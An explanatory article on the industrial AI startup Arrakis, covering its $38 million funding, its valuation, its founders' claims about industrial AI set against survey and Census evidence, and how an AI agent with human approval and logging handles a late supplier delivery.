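# Arrakis: the industrial AI startup that emerged from stealth with $38 million

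## What is Arrakis, and what did it raise?

On 22 July 2026 Arrakis, a startup with offices in London and Paris, announced that it had raised $30 million from investors, bringing its total funding to about $38 million. Arrakis builds AI agents for industrial companies and installs them in the software those companies already use. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses and carries out steps with software tools until a task is done. If a delivery is late, a chatbot can explain what the buyer should do, but an agent with the right permissions can look up the order, write to the supplier, read the reply and enter the new date in the company's records.

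Rafael Quintanilla, a former investor at the venture capital firm Accel, founded Arrakis with several colleagues in January 2026, less than seven months before the announcement. In its press release, the company named six markets: aerospace, energy, logistics, manufacturing, construction and telecommunications. That is a wide range for a staff of about 15. All six involve industrial operations, the work of making, moving, buying, maintaining and accounting for physical goods, and Quintanilla is betting that AI will make more money there than in offices.

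Kahn (2026), in *Arrakis, betting AI's biggest payoff is in industrial sectors not office work*, the Fortune article that broke the news, reported that the company calls its product an AI "operating system". By this Arrakis means a layer of software that connects AI agents to a customer's existing systems, some of them decades old, so that the customer need not replace them. Its engineers, known in the trade as forward-deployed engineers, work inside the customer's organisation while they build and adapt the agents, and the company promises results within weeks. It also describes its platform as model-agnostic, meaning that a customer can swap one supplier's language model for another's.

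The headlines described Arrakis as "emerging from stealth". A startup in stealth avoids publicity, often to keep rivals from noticing it or because it has nothing to show yet. But some details about Arrakis were already public. ResumeGeni's *Founding Forward Deployed Engineer (+ Equity) at Arrakis Technologies* (2026), a job advert of 14 March, gave the company's name, its backing from Accel and its plan to build an operating system for "the physical economy". A fuller version from the recruiter, Jack & Jill's *Founding Forward Deployed Engineer at Arrakis Technologies*, said the engineer would work alongside commodity traders as well as manufacturers. Commodity trading is not among the six markets listed in July, which may reflect a change of plan or only of wording.

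### Founders, staff and customers

Quintanilla was a vice president at Accel. *Tackling Industrial AI's Last Mile Problem* (De Rycker, 2026) names Cambridge Aerospace and Omnea among his investments there. Kahn reports that Quintanilla spent most of a year travelling through the United States, Europe and the Middle East to develop the firm's view of defence and industrial resilience, and left to start a company because so little of the AI he saw at Accel had reached industrial firms. Accel partner Sonali de Rycker then backed him.

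Accounts differ on who founded Arrakis with him. The company names Haroun Beltaifa, Romain Fouilland and Mikhail Galkov. According to Tech.eu's *OpenAI and Datadog leaders back AI deployment startup Arrakis*, Beltaifa and Fouilland came from Palantir, the American data-analysis company, and Galkov had been an engineer at Delivery Hero, the food-delivery group. De Rycker adds a fourth co-founder, Chester Thompson, and writes Galkov's first name as Michael. Her essay has the same date as the press release, so a late arrival or departure does not explain the difference. A company can give the title of co-founder to whomever it likes, and Accel may consider Thompson a co-founder while Arrakis's press office does not. The company's count of three seems safer to use.

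Quintanilla told Kahn that about half of his team also came from Palantir, which means seven or eight people in a company of roughly 15, including a former head of Palantir's procurement and supply-chain team. Palantir was placing its engineers with customers long before the current wave of AI, so they have probably done this kind of work before. De Rycker's list of the team's other past employers includes the software company Datadog, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, the investment firm KKR, the financial app Revolut and Uber. The only manufacturer on the list is ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips. The team has a strong background in getting software into large organisations, but it is harder to tell how many of its members have run a plant or a fleet.

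Kahn said Arrakis has five customers. The Next Web's *Arrakis emerges from stealth with $38 million to bring AI to factories* reports that the company describes all five as paying, which matters because young companies sometimes count free trials. De Rycker wrote of "significant customer demand across eight countries". That is compatible with five customers, because demand can include companies that have asked for a proposal but not signed anything, and one large customer may want agents for its offices in several countries. Five is the firmer number, and demand in eight countries is weak evidence of revenue.

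Arrakis has not named any of the five. It says they include energy, logistics and industrial companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange. It also says it has signed its "first US customer", and if that means it has only one American customer so far, at least one of the New York-listed companies must be foreign. That would be plausible, since many shipping companies run from Europe list their shares in New York, and the only customer Quintanilla described to Kahn in any detail is a shipping company whose name is protected by a non-disclosure agreement. Quintanilla also said he had made the most progress with family-controlled businesses, because their owners think long term and can push a project through from the top. This is consistent with the press release, since a family can control a listed company. Outsiders have very little to check, however, and nobody has published the size of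 any contract.

### Where the $38 million came from

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies that have little to offer a bank as security. They expect to lose money on many of these companies and earn it back many times over on a few. They invest in rounds. The seed round, usually the first substantial one, pays for an early version of the product and the search for customers. Series A is the first of the lettered rounds that follow, and typically comes when the company can show demand for its product and needs money to sell more of it. One firm "leads" each round, which means it negotiates the price and terms and normally invests the most.

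Accel led the $7.5 million seed round. Blossom Capital, a London venture firm, led the $30 million Series A, joined by Accel and three lesser-known investors, GFC, MainObject and Rerail. How the five divided the $30 million is not public. The two rounds total $37.5 million, which Arrakis rounded to "around $38 million" and Tech.eu reported as "nearly $40m".

A US regulatory filing almost certainly records the seed round. A company that sells shares privately in the United States files a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. Innolope's *Arrakis Corp* summarises one that a Delaware company of that name filed on 20 April 2026, reporting that it had sold $7,330,802 of shares out of a planned $7,375,802. The name differs slightly from Arrakis Technologies, Inc., under which Arrakis (2026) issued the German version of its press release.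 But the form lists an officer called Rafael Quintanilla, with several more family names, and the planned amount is within 2% of the $7.5 million reported in the press. DisclosureQuest, a site that indexes SEC filings, has an entry without a company name that matches the date, amount, industry and state. In that entry, the issuer declined to disclose its revenue, as the form allows.

Form D also helps date the seed round. The Next Web reports that the round closed in March, and the job advert named Accel by the middle of that month. But a company must file the form within 15 days of first selling shares, so if Arrakis filed on time, its 20 April filing points to a first sale in early April. Investors often agree terms some weeks before signing the final contracts, which would explain all three dates. Arrakis says that it raised its money "in just six months", counting from its foundation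 in January, while Tech.eu says "over three months", apparently counting from the seed round. Either way, the second round came quickly, within about four months of the first.

In its April filing, Arrakis Corp gave New York as its place of business, three months before the company announced that it would open an office there. Startups with European staff often set up a parent company in Delaware because American investors know its law. The New York address may be an employee's, or it may not be tied to any particular person.

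Several individuals also invested. Arrakis names Olivier Pomel, chief executive of Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems; Olivier Godement, head of business products at OpenAI; and Junaid Hussain, founder of Cambridge Aerospace (spelled Hussein in the English press release, but Hussain in the German one and on Tech.eu). All three know the technology, but they also have connections to Quintanilla or Arrakis. Quintanilla backed Cambridge Aerospace while he was at Accel, and members of his team used to work at Datadog. OpenAI supplies some of the models with which Arrakis begins its projects, though Accel, as Quintanilla mentioned to Kahn, has invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Early investors usually back people they already know, and there is nothing improper in that, but it makes the list better evidence of Quintanilla's standing than of how well the agents work.

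### What a valuation of $140 million means

The Series A valued Arrakis at $140 million post-money, according to what Quintanilla, the chief executive, told Kahn. He is the only source for the figure, since Arrakis left it out of the press release and The Next Web credits it to Fortune, though misstating it would mean publicly contradicting his own investors.

Post-money valuation is the value put on a company immediately after a new investment, with that investment counted in. Subtract the new money and the result is the pre-money valuation, the price that the investors put on the company as they found it:

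$140 million − $30 million = $110 million.

The share of the company that the new money bought is the investment divided by the post-money valuation:

$30 million ÷ $140 million = 21.4%.

Everyone who held shares before the round now holds a smaller slice. A founder with 10% of Arrakis in June would have 7.9% after it. (This assumes that all $30 million went into new shares, which is the normal arrangement. If some of it bought out earlier holders, the company itself received less.)

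The Series A investors paid $30 million for 21.4% of the shares, and the $140 million post-money valuation applies that price to all the others. Those other shares may well be worth less, because venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which entitles them to their money back before the founders and staff receive anything. Suppose the Series A investors have this right and another company bought Arrakis for $50 million. They could take their $30 million first, whereas 21.4% of the price would be only $10.7 million. The terms of the Arrakis shares are not public, so the example shows only why a post-money valuation tends to overstate a company's worth.

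Arrakis's pre-money valuation of $110 million is high compared with US Series A companies overall, but not necessarily compared with AI companies. Cravath's *Venture Capital & Growth Equity Insights* (2026) puts the median pre-money valuation of a US Series A at $64 million in the first half of 2026, up 32% on 2025. Arrakis's valuation is 1.7 times that. The New York law firm's newsletter uses data from the research company PitchBook and an American trade association, and its median covers companies of every kind. The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars*, citing PitchBook's August figures, says that AI companies' Series A valuations are roughly double those of other companies.

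These numbers give a rough range for the median American AI startup. The median for all companies must lie between the median for AI companies and the median for the rest, so if the AI median is twice the other, it must be between $64 million and $128 million. Arrakis falls in the upper half of that range. By American standards, its price is high for a startup but unremarkable for an AI startup.

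Arrakis's $110 million valuation looks steeper by European standards. Development Corporate, a business blog that cites PitchBook, gives a 2025 European median of €34.9 million for Series A and Series B companies combined. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, Arrakis's valuation is about €96 million, or 2.7 times that median. The gap to a typical European Series A is probably wider still, because Series B companies are older and more highly valued, which should push the median up. However, valuations have risen since 2025, which would narrow the gap. Crowdfund Insider's *European VC Valuations Surge in Early 2026* (2026) reports a median of €8.6 million for the first quarter of 2026, but that figure is too broad to settle the comparison because it covers all stages, including many companies much smaller than Arrakis.

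Arrakis's valuation is perhaps less striking than how fast it rose. Investors measure this by the step-up, the pre-money valuation of a new round divided by the post-money valuation of the one before. Neither Arrakis nor De Rycker gave a price for the seed round. PitchBook (2026) puts the median American seed valuation at $18.4 million pre-money in the first quarter of the year. If Accel paid that price, Arrakis was worth $25.9 million after the seed round, and the Series A was a step-up of 4.2 times in about four months. The median step-up for AI companies this year is 2.2 times, according to The Next Web. To match that, Arrakis would have needed a valuation of $50 million after the seed round, when it was some three months old. So either Accel paid far more than the usual seed price, or the valuation rose far faster than usual, or possibly both.

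The sums are small by the standards of 2026. According to Cravath's newsletter, AI companies took 86% of the venture capital invested in American startups in the first half of the year, and rounds of $100 million or more made up about 88% of the total. Cravath also reports that median valuations at every stage had passed their 2021 peak. Much of Arrakis's price therefore reflects how highly investors valued AI startups in general that summer, and a different company with similar founders would have benefited in the same way.

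### Why the investors bought

In the press release, Blossom Capital founder Ophelia Brown praised the team's mix of technical and operational skill and pointed to its early success with customers. She argued that many companies build AI for the edges of a large business, whereas Arrakis works on the difficult operational problems in the middle of it. The deal also fits Blossom's usual approach. In *Blossom partner Ophelia Brown*, an undated profile for the news site Sifted, Lewin writes that the firm makes only five or six Series A investments a year and looks for companies that are thinking of expanding abroad, especially to the United States.

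De Rycker writes that industrial companies want AI but run on old software, scattered data and manual work, and that most of their AI projects never reach production, where daily work depends on them. She calls the stretch between a promising trial and production the last mile. She says fewer than 10% of companies have got agents into production at scale, but gives no source. She thinks Arrakis can close the gap because its engineers work with the customer's staff, its agents fit into existing systems and its customers keep control of their data. She also likes the pricing, which ties a large part of the fee to results. She spoke to Kahn mostly about the founder, whom she credited with "curiosity, hustle and tireless drive".

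Both women were speaking on the day of the announcement about a company in which their firms had just bought shares, so they were unlikely to dwell on its weaknesses. Their firms' investments are better evidence than their statements, and Blossom's is stronger evidence than Accel's. Accel was backing a former colleague with whom De Rycker had worked for years, at a point when there can hardly have been a product to examine. Blossom came in later and set the price of the larger round. It could presumably ask to see contracts and speak to customers, and it still valued the company as it stood at $110 million. That is a point in Arrakis's favour, but it is one investor's judgement, made after half a year of trading at most, in a market where investors were competing hard for AI companies.

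### What the money is for

Arrakis says that it will triple its staff, open offices in New York and the Middle East, and strengthen its platform and its security. Tripling a staff of roughly 15 gives 45 people. If each of them costs $250,000 a year in salary, taxes, travel and office space (an assumption, since the company has not published its costs), the annual bill is

45 × $250,000 = $11.25 million,

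and $37.5 million would cover it for about 3.3 years, before any revenue and before the cost of running the AI models.

Some of that estimate's assumptions make it too long, and others make it too short. Arrakis had already spent some of its seed money by July, and the $30 million alone would pay the same staff for 2.7 years. Experienced AI engineers in London and New York can cost much more than $250,000. At $350,000 each, the $30 million would last 1.9 years. But hiring 30 people will take time, so the company's costs will start well below the full amount. Its customers also pay it, though about half of the usual fee depends on hitting a performance target. Two to three years seems a fair guess.

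Startups generally begin raising their next round well before the money from the last one runs out, so Arrakis would need to approach investors again in 2028 or sooner. By then, investors will want to see revenue. They may also be less eager than in 2026. Cravath cautions that a change in sentiment about AI could hit the venture market especially hard, because so much of its money is invested in a few AI companies. A high valuation in one round also makes the next one harder to raise, since new investors would have to value Arrakis above $140 million for existing shareholders to avoid a loss on paper.

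### Since the announcement

UKTN's *AI startup Arrakis emerges from stealth with £22.5m round*, a short item of 24 July that mostly follows the press release, appears to be the latest news report on the company as of early December 2026. No report has named a customer, confirmed that the New York or Middle East office has opened, or announced a senior hire. The British and French company registers may hold more, such as the names of directors or the date a local subsidiary was formed. The July figures of five customers and roughly 15 employees are still the most recent public ones, and all of them come from the company. Four and a half months without news is not in itself a bad sign for a company that has just raised money and whose customers insist on confidentiality.

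## Is the case for AI in industrial operations sound?

Arrakis's pitch relies on two figures, both given without a source. Quintanilla told Kahn that most AI investment had gone to the 30% of workers who sit behind a desk, and that the real return lay in "the 70% running industrial operations". The 70% figure is wrong as stated. De Rycker said that fewer than 10% of companies have agents in production at scale, and she uses this to argue that most companies need help to get the return Quintanilla describes. Her figure is true only under a narrow definition, though the problem she describes is real.

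### Who are the 70%?

Industrial companies employ far fewer than 70% of workers. In the United States, manufacturing, construction, transport and warehousing, utilities and mining accounted for 17% of jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Adding wholesale trade and farming brings that to 21%. The bureau counts self-employed people separately, but even if all of them worked in these industries, the total would be only 27%.

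International figures are a little higher. The International Labour Organization (ILO) defines industry as mining, manufacturing, construction and utilities. On that definition, industry had about 24% of the world's jobs in 2022, according to Intelpoint's *Employment distribution worldwide in 2022*, and 23.9% of the European Union's in 2025, according to HistorySaid's *European Union Industry Employment 2020s*. Both sites republish World Bank data. The definition leaves out transport, so the share in Arrakis's markets must be somewhat larger. But it also includes many office workers. Our World in Data's *Industry jobs as a share of total employment* explains that the ILO classifies employees by their company's industry, whatever their job, so an accountant at a steelworks counts as an industrial worker.

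Counting by occupation avoids that problem. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by major occupational group*, about 37 million Americans had jobs making, moving, building or repairing things in 2024, or 22% of total employment.

Quintanilla's 70% looks more like a figure for all workers without desks. The consulting firm BCG puts these "deskless" workers at 70–80% of the global workforce, or 2.7 billion people. An earlier release, from BCG (2022), gave 75–80% and included people who work in shops and hospitals as well as in factories, construction, distribution and transport. The venture capital firm Emergence uses the same 2.7 billion in *Introducing "The State of Technology for the Deskless Workforce"*, where it recalls arguing in 2018 that Silicon Valley had built almost exclusively for people at desks. Quintanilla may have reached his number some other way, but if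 he took it from estimates like these, he applied a figure that includes nurses and shop assistants to industrial operations.

Even as an estimate of deskless workers' share of jobs, 70% is too high for a rich country. In America, 64% of jobs are outside management, business and finance, computing, engineering, science, law, social services, the arts and office support. That generous count includes teachers, cooks, cleaners and sales staff.

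Kahn also reports a weaker version of the argument, that many more jobs involve producing and moving physical goods than working with software. This is also false in the United States, where mostly desk-based occupations account for 36% of jobs and making, moving, building and repairing account for 22%. It may be true worldwide, but probably only if farm workers are counted, and Arrakis does not list farming among its markets.

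The other half of Quintanilla's claim, that AI has so far mainly served offices, is better supported. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the latest annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, asked 1,719 people in May and June how far their organisations had got with AI. About 12% said their organisations had moved beyond trials of AI agents in IT and were expanding their use, compared with 3% in manufacturing, the lowest share of the 11 business functions in the survey. These are percentages of the whole sample, which includes organisations without factories, such as banks and law firms, so the gap is likely to be narrower among manufacturers, though it probably still exists.

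### More workers need not mean more return

A return on investment is the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. For AI, the return depends on how much of the work it can do, what that work is worth and how much the system costs to install. A large group of workers may offer a small return if AI can do little for each of them.

Wages roughly indicate what work is worth. Four groups of American office occupations (management, business and finance, computing, and administrative support) had 29% of jobs in 2024, close to Quintanilla's 30%. Multiplying each group's jobs by its median wage gives about $4.0 trillion in total. The four groups that make, move, build and repair things had 22% of jobs, and the same calculation gives about $1.8 trillion. So if AI saved everyone a tenth of their time, the time saved in office jobs would be worth more than twice as much as the time saved in the other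 four groups. A language model can also do more of an accountant's job than of a welder's.

But wages understate what is at stake in industry. A missing part can stop an assembly line, and a ship waiting for paperwork costs its owner money every day, so a purchasing clerk's mistake may cost a manufacturer many times the clerk's salary. This seems a much better argument for Arrakis than the 70%, and it concerns people at desks. Quintanilla could add that investors have crowded into office software, so the next dollar will earn more elsewhere. That is possible, although investors sometimes neglect a market because its returns are poor.

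McKinsey's survey offers him some support. Among respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, 41% told Tinkoff and colleagues that it had cut costs in that function in the past year, the highest share for any function. Manufacturing came third with 37%, well ahead of IT at 28%. Most of the supply chain savings were modest, since 28% reported cuts of 10% or less. The respondents were also judging their own projects, and companies that already use AI in their supply chains may have started with the easiest cases. Still, if AI saved money only in office work, one would expect supply chain management and manufacturing to rank near the bottom.

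The two publicly described Arrakis projects, on cash-flow reporting and procurement, both involve desk work inside industrial companies. Quintanilla told Kahn that his approach "always starts with HQ" and moves to field operations later if the customer wants it. For now, Arrakis is selling to industry's desk workers, who are a smaller group than the 70% but may be more profitable.

### What AI has done for factories so far

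The most detailed evidence on AI and industrial output comes from American factories, and it shows losses at first. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory survey of manufacturers, and analysed answers from about 28,500 plants for 2021. The questions covered six uses, including production scheduling, quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, as well as specific technologies such as machine vision (software that interprets images, for example to spot a defective part) and AI-enabled robots.

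Only 22.8% of plants used any AI. The survey predates ChatGPT, so nearly all of that AI was for prediction or vision, and none of the plants can have had agents like those Arrakis installs. The researchers used the answers to build an index of how much AI each plant used. They measured it in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the plants differ.

Plants that used more AI were slightly less productive. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour, equipment and other inputs. The researchers adjusted for each plant's size, industry, age, management practices and other technology. But this correlation cannot show whether AI caused the lower productivity.

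To get closer to a cause, they compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. Their assumption is that AI expertise makes a plant more likely to adopt AI but does not otherwise affect how well it runs. Plants without the skills gap used 0.083 standard deviations more AI, and they produced about 6% less value for their size, or 0.064 less in logarithms. If AI explains the whole of that difference, the effect of a full standard deviation is

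−0.064 ÷ 0.083 = −0.77,

which converts to a fall of 54% in output per worker. A fuller calculation that also allows for equipment gives a 44% fall in total factor productivity.

The direction of the effect is more believable than its enormous size, because the division multiplies a small difference by 12. If the two groups of plants differ in some other way that affects output, it multiplies the effect of that difference too. In one of several checks, McElheran and colleagues looked at workshops that make one-off products, where expertise did not lead to more AI use. Expertise did not go with significantly lower output there either, which is what one would expect if it affects output only through AI. The researchers also stress that the 44% applies to marginal adopters, the roughly 3% of plants that took up AI only because they happened to have the skills. Companies with good data and a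 clear use for AI should do better.

A separate dataset tracks about 55,000 manufacturing firms over time. Between 2012 and 2017, firms lost about 2% in productivity for each standard deviation of AI they took up. Those with more AI in 2017 then grew faster until 2021, by 0.8% in jobs, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in revenue per worker. Economists call a dip followed by a rise a J-curve, though the rise here is shallow. The two periods use somewhat different measures of productivity, but taken at face value, the later gain in revenue per worker made up less than a fifth of the earlier loss. The later figures also leave out firms that closed, and McElheran and colleagues warn that the long-term effects could be less favorable than their estimates.

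In the 2021 survey, plants more than 25 years old suffered almost all of the losses, which is awkward for Arrakis because it sells to businesses with decades-old systems. The researchers attribute about half of the old plants' loss to their dropping management practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff and making sure everyone knew the production targets. Stocks of half-finished goods also rose, a sign that production was flowing less smoothly.

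It is uncertain how much of this applies to agents. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, but an agent that chases suppliers from head office does not rearrange a production line, so it may spare the customer most of the disruption. One finding in the study may also support Arrakis's practice of starting at headquarters. The marginal adopters, which had the large losses, were about half as likely as other plants to share a site with their head office, and the researchers suggest that distance from the company's leaders may have made the change harder. However, an agent that takes over purchasing changes who does what, and people can lose good habits in an office as well as in a factory.

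McElheran and colleagues note that studies based on other official surveys, including one of German firms by Czarnitzki and colleagues (2023), contradict each other on the short-term effect. The AI measured in those studies also predates agents.

### Where the 10% comes from

De Rycker's figure probably comes from McKinsey. Its April 2026 article *Building the foundations for agentic AI at scale* reported that nearly two-thirds of enterprises had tried agents, but under 10% had expanded their use far enough to get "tangible value" from them. McKinsey's test is stricter than De Rycker's, because an agent can do useful work every day before anyone has shown that it pays.

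McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of respondents' organisations were scaling agents in at least one business function and another 39% were experimenting with them. Together that is 62%, which matches the "nearly two-thirds" of the later article. In any one function, such as IT or marketing, no more than 10% of respondents reported scaling agents. A company that uses agents widely only in IT belongs in the 23%, but counts as a "no" for the other ten of the 11 functions. Leaving out the words "in any one function" therefore makes the share of organisations scaling agents look like less than 10% instead of 23%.

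McKinsey had used a similar figure before, to measure something different. Digital Commerce 360 reported the firm's warning that fewer than 10% of "vertical" AI use cases, those built for one function, reach production. The warning seems to come from McKinsey's *Seizing the agentic AI advantage*. The figure counts projects, so a company with one success and nine failures would have a similarly low rate and still have AI in production.

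By the early summer of 2026, the share had risen. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion were scaling agents in one or more functions, as were 22% of smaller ones. Weighted by the number of respondents, that is 29%. De Rycker could not have used these results, which came out in August, a few weeks after she wrote. At the high end, in ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, 51% of 740 senior leaders at very large companies said they had agents in live production. ChapsVision sells enterprise software, and "live" could mean one agent in one team. The report itself casts doubt on the number, under a heading that calls agentic AI adoption a "misconception".

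Wider use of AI has yet to show up in profits. The share of organisations scaling AI of all kinds across the business rose from 38% in 2025 to 44% in 2026. Over the same period, the share of respondents who told Tinkoff and colleagues that AI had made any contribution to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, roughly its operating profit) fell from 39% to 37%. Most of those who reported a contribution in 2025 put it at less than 5% of EBIT. Even so, 80% of individual workers said that AI had made them more productive.

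These are weak measurements. The survey covers people at every level, many of whom can't know how AI affected their employer's profit, and it does not separate agents from chatbots. McKinsey also sells advice on the problem it is measuring. Even so, these flaws don't easily explain why the figure stayed at 37% during a year of rapid growth in AI use. The result could mean that there is a large market for anyone who can turn AI projects into profit, which is what Arrakis offers, or that many of the projects were not worth much to begin with.

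About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. Successful companies may have more time and money for redesign, so this does not prove that redesign works. But it is a caution for a supplier that promises quick results. Arrakis's customers can keep their old software and still have to change the work around it, and those changes may take longer than setting up the software.

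### Why pilots stall

A pilot is a limited trial, often with a tidy sample of data and a few willing staff, while a system in production has to handle whatever comes up in the company's daily work. Several things can go wrong in the move from pilot to production.

Companies complain most about their data. Eight in ten told McKinsey that data limitations were holding back their agents. A supplier may appear under different names in old emails, a buyer's spreadsheet and the company's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the central software that records orders, stock, invoices and payments. Engineers can match the names by hand for a trial with 50 suppliers, but not for 5,000. Other surveys give lower figures, with 42% naming data access and quality in Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* and 31% blaming data silos, stores of data that other departments cannot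 easily use, in ChapsVision's survey. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference, and all three companies sell products or services that they say will help.

Old software comes a close second, or first in Anthropic's survey, where 46% named integration with existing systems. A legacy system, one that a company still depends on and cannot easily replace, may give other programs no modern way to read or change its records. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found in the Census data that plants with cloud computing and predictive software were more likely to use AI, while older computer systems on the premises made no such difference. Replacing old software is risky. Lazarus (2026), in *AI startup Axiamatic raises $54 million*, cites McKinsey research suggesting that about 70% of major change programmes run late, go over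 budget or miss their goals, and that ERP projects do even worse. Arrakis's offer to work with existing systems probably appeals to companies that have been through such a project.

Some of what an agent needs to know is not recorded in any system. A planner may have learned that one supplier's "two weeks" means four, or that a certain customer never minds a late delivery. Without that knowledge, an agent will make decisions that look right on paper but frustrate the people involved. The evidence for this is indirect. McElheran and colleagues describe earlier research on a car factory where managers learned a great deal about production from the problems workers noted on whiteboards. Their own finding about old plants also suggests that losing such habits hurts a plant. Neither shows how many AI pilots fail for this reason, and such failures may be hard to count because nobody records what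 the agent did not know.

It is also often unclear who is responsible for the agent. An agent that orders parts affects purchasing, finance and IT, and each department can assume that another will pay for it, check its work and answer for its mistakes. Digital Commerce 360 reports that McKinsey sees organisational silos and poor alignment among leaders as major barriers, and 39% of respondents in Anthropic's survey named change management as a barrier. Companies that reported large profits from AI to Tinkoff and colleagues were twice as likely as the others to report visible commitment from senior leaders and a set way of measuring results. Quintanilla's success with family-controlled businesses is consistent with these findings.

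Security is another concern. A pilot can often run on copies of real data, but an agent in production needs a login and permission to change records, and somebody has to decide what it may see and do. ChapsVision found that 38% of leaders feared giving agents access to sensitive or regulated data, but that figure doesn't measure how many projects those fears have stopped.

De Rycker's list of hurdles covers data, governance, integration, knowledge of the customer's processes and the design of the right solution. It leaves out the simpler possibility that the project costs more than it is worth. When McElheran and colleagues asked plant managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, 43% named cost, 28% said they could not find a use for it and only 12% named a lack of expertise. Those answers are from 2021 and include plants that never ran a pilot, but Forrester's *The State Of Agentic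 AI In 2026* also identifies money as the main obstacle, arguing that doubts about the return keep companies stuck in pilots. A company is right to cancel a pilot that shows an idea to be poor, and no supplier could have rescued that project. The number of stalled pilots therefore overstates the market for companies like Arrakis.

### Were the models too weak?

De Rycker writes that the main hurdle "isn't the technology, but everything around it", a view to be expected from an investor in a company that does the work around the technology. The opposing view is that agents stalled because their models made too many mistakes, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to complete a purchase and gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes only 67% of purchases without a mistake (0.98²⁰). At 99.9% per step, the figure is 98%. A better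 model can therefore make a failed pilot work without changes to the customer's data or software.

Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* gives this view some support. Engineering leaders rated reliability as the weakest part of their systems, and fewer than one in three teams were satisfied with their tools for monitoring and testing agents. But Cleanlab is another vendor with an interest in the answer, and models have improved a great deal since 2025. Forrester now considers it proven that agents can work for days at a time, and blames failures on companies that have never learned to coordinate many agents, control their access and give them the right information.

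Companies probably need more than better models to scale AI agents. Between the summer of 2025 and the early summer of 2026, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%, even though both could buy the same models. Running costs do not seem to explain the difference, since about one in five organisations, large or small, limits its use of AI because of them. A more likely explanation is that better models made more projects possible, and large companies had the engineers and data to carry them out.

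De Rycker is therefore probably right that the work around the model is now the main obstacle, at least for smaller companies. That is good for Arrakis, but the businesses that most need its help may be the least able to pay for engineers on site. Large companies have the money, but their leaders are increasingly asking what they would need to build AI tools themselves, according to Lieven Van der Veken, one of the McKinsey partners behind the 2026 survey.

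## How does an AI agent work inside an industrial company?

Arrakis has outlined its method but disclosed few details. In its press release, Arrakis promises to have agents running in a customer's existing systems in "weeks, not quarters". According to a job advert from the recruiter Jack & Jill, posted on JobsRadar, Arrakis's engineers map how the customer's staff work and install "Arrakis OS" in places such as trading floors and purchasing departments. Applicants need experience with databases and APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program query or instruct another). Quintanilla told Kahn that the system also learns from operators' corrections.

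Arrakis does not seem to have published a technical design. But agents for business software mostly work the same way, and nothing Arrakis has said suggests that its agents are different.

### An "operating system" for agents

An operating system such as Windows divides a computer's memory and processing time among programs, and gives them a common way to use files, screens and networks. Arrakis seems to use the phrase by analogy for its own layer of software.

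Other sellers use the term for different products. Techzine's *Airrived introduces the ‘Agentic OS’. What does that mean?* describes a startup whose "agentic OS" covers computer security, identity management and IT support, and notes that ServiceNow calls its central layer a "control tower". Intel promotes an "operating system" called ARCos that controls factory robots. A buyer learns more from asking which systems the agents can reach and what they can change there than from the label.

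NVIDIA's *Multi-Agent Warehouse AI Command Layer Enables Operational Excellence and Supply Chain Intelligence* describes one such layer in detail. The layer sits above the ERP system and the software that tracks goods in a warehouse. A planning agent breaks each request into steps and passes them to other agents, which specialise in equipment, staffing, safety, forecasting or documents. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the design, which runs on its own software, and gives no results from a working warehouse. The code is public, unlike that of Arrakis OS.

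### One late delivery, step by step

A language model only produces text. To do anything else, such as look up an order, it writes a request in a fixed format. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The harness also supplies the agent's instructions, checks and permissions. The model and harness take turns until the task is done or the harness stops the agent because it has run for too long.

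A pump manufacturer, for example, has ordered 500 rubber seals for delivery on 10 March. On 2 March, the supplier emails to say that 200 of them will be three weeks late. The harness monitors the inbox, and an email like this triggers it to start the agent. It could also start the agent every morning or whenever stock runs low.

The agent reads the email and looks up the order in the ERP system. It opens the production planner's spreadsheet, which shows that the plant needs 420 seals by 28 March. It also searches old emails and finds that another supplier quoted for the same seal in January.

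Some of these records disagree. The email has the supplier's trading name and the ERP system has its legal name, so the agent must work out that both names refer to the same company. The ERP system lists 40 seals in the storeroom, but the planner's spreadsheet lists 90. With 300 new seals arriving on time, the plant is 80 short if the ERP figure is right and 30 short if the planner's is. A good agent asks someone to count the seals, because it can't settle the difference by reasoning.

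Suppose there are 40. The agent proposes to buy 100 seals at €12 each from the other supplier, which does not accept smaller orders. The harness then applies the company's rules to check that the supplier is approved, that €1,200 is within the budget, and that the seals will arrive by 28 March. Ordinary code can do this, and it applies a rule the same way every time, which a language model may not.

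A buyer now approves, changes or rejects the order. Companies can also let routine cases through without human review. NVIDIA's design, for example, accepts some documents automatically, sends others for a quick check or expert review, and marks the rest for reprocessing.

After approval, the agent enters the new order in the ERP system, changes the delivery date on the old one and emails both suppliers. It should then reread the records to check that the changes went through. If the connection fails halfway, the agent must check whether the order already exists before trying again, or the company may buy the seals twice. The harness logs what the agent read and proposed, who approved it and which records changed. Without this log, it would be very hard to trace a wrong order to its cause.

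Companies automated parts of this work long before language models. A conventional program can reorder seals when stock runs low, as long as the information is in the expected place. A language model can also work with less orderly sources, such as an email written for a person or a spreadsheet that only the planner fully understands.

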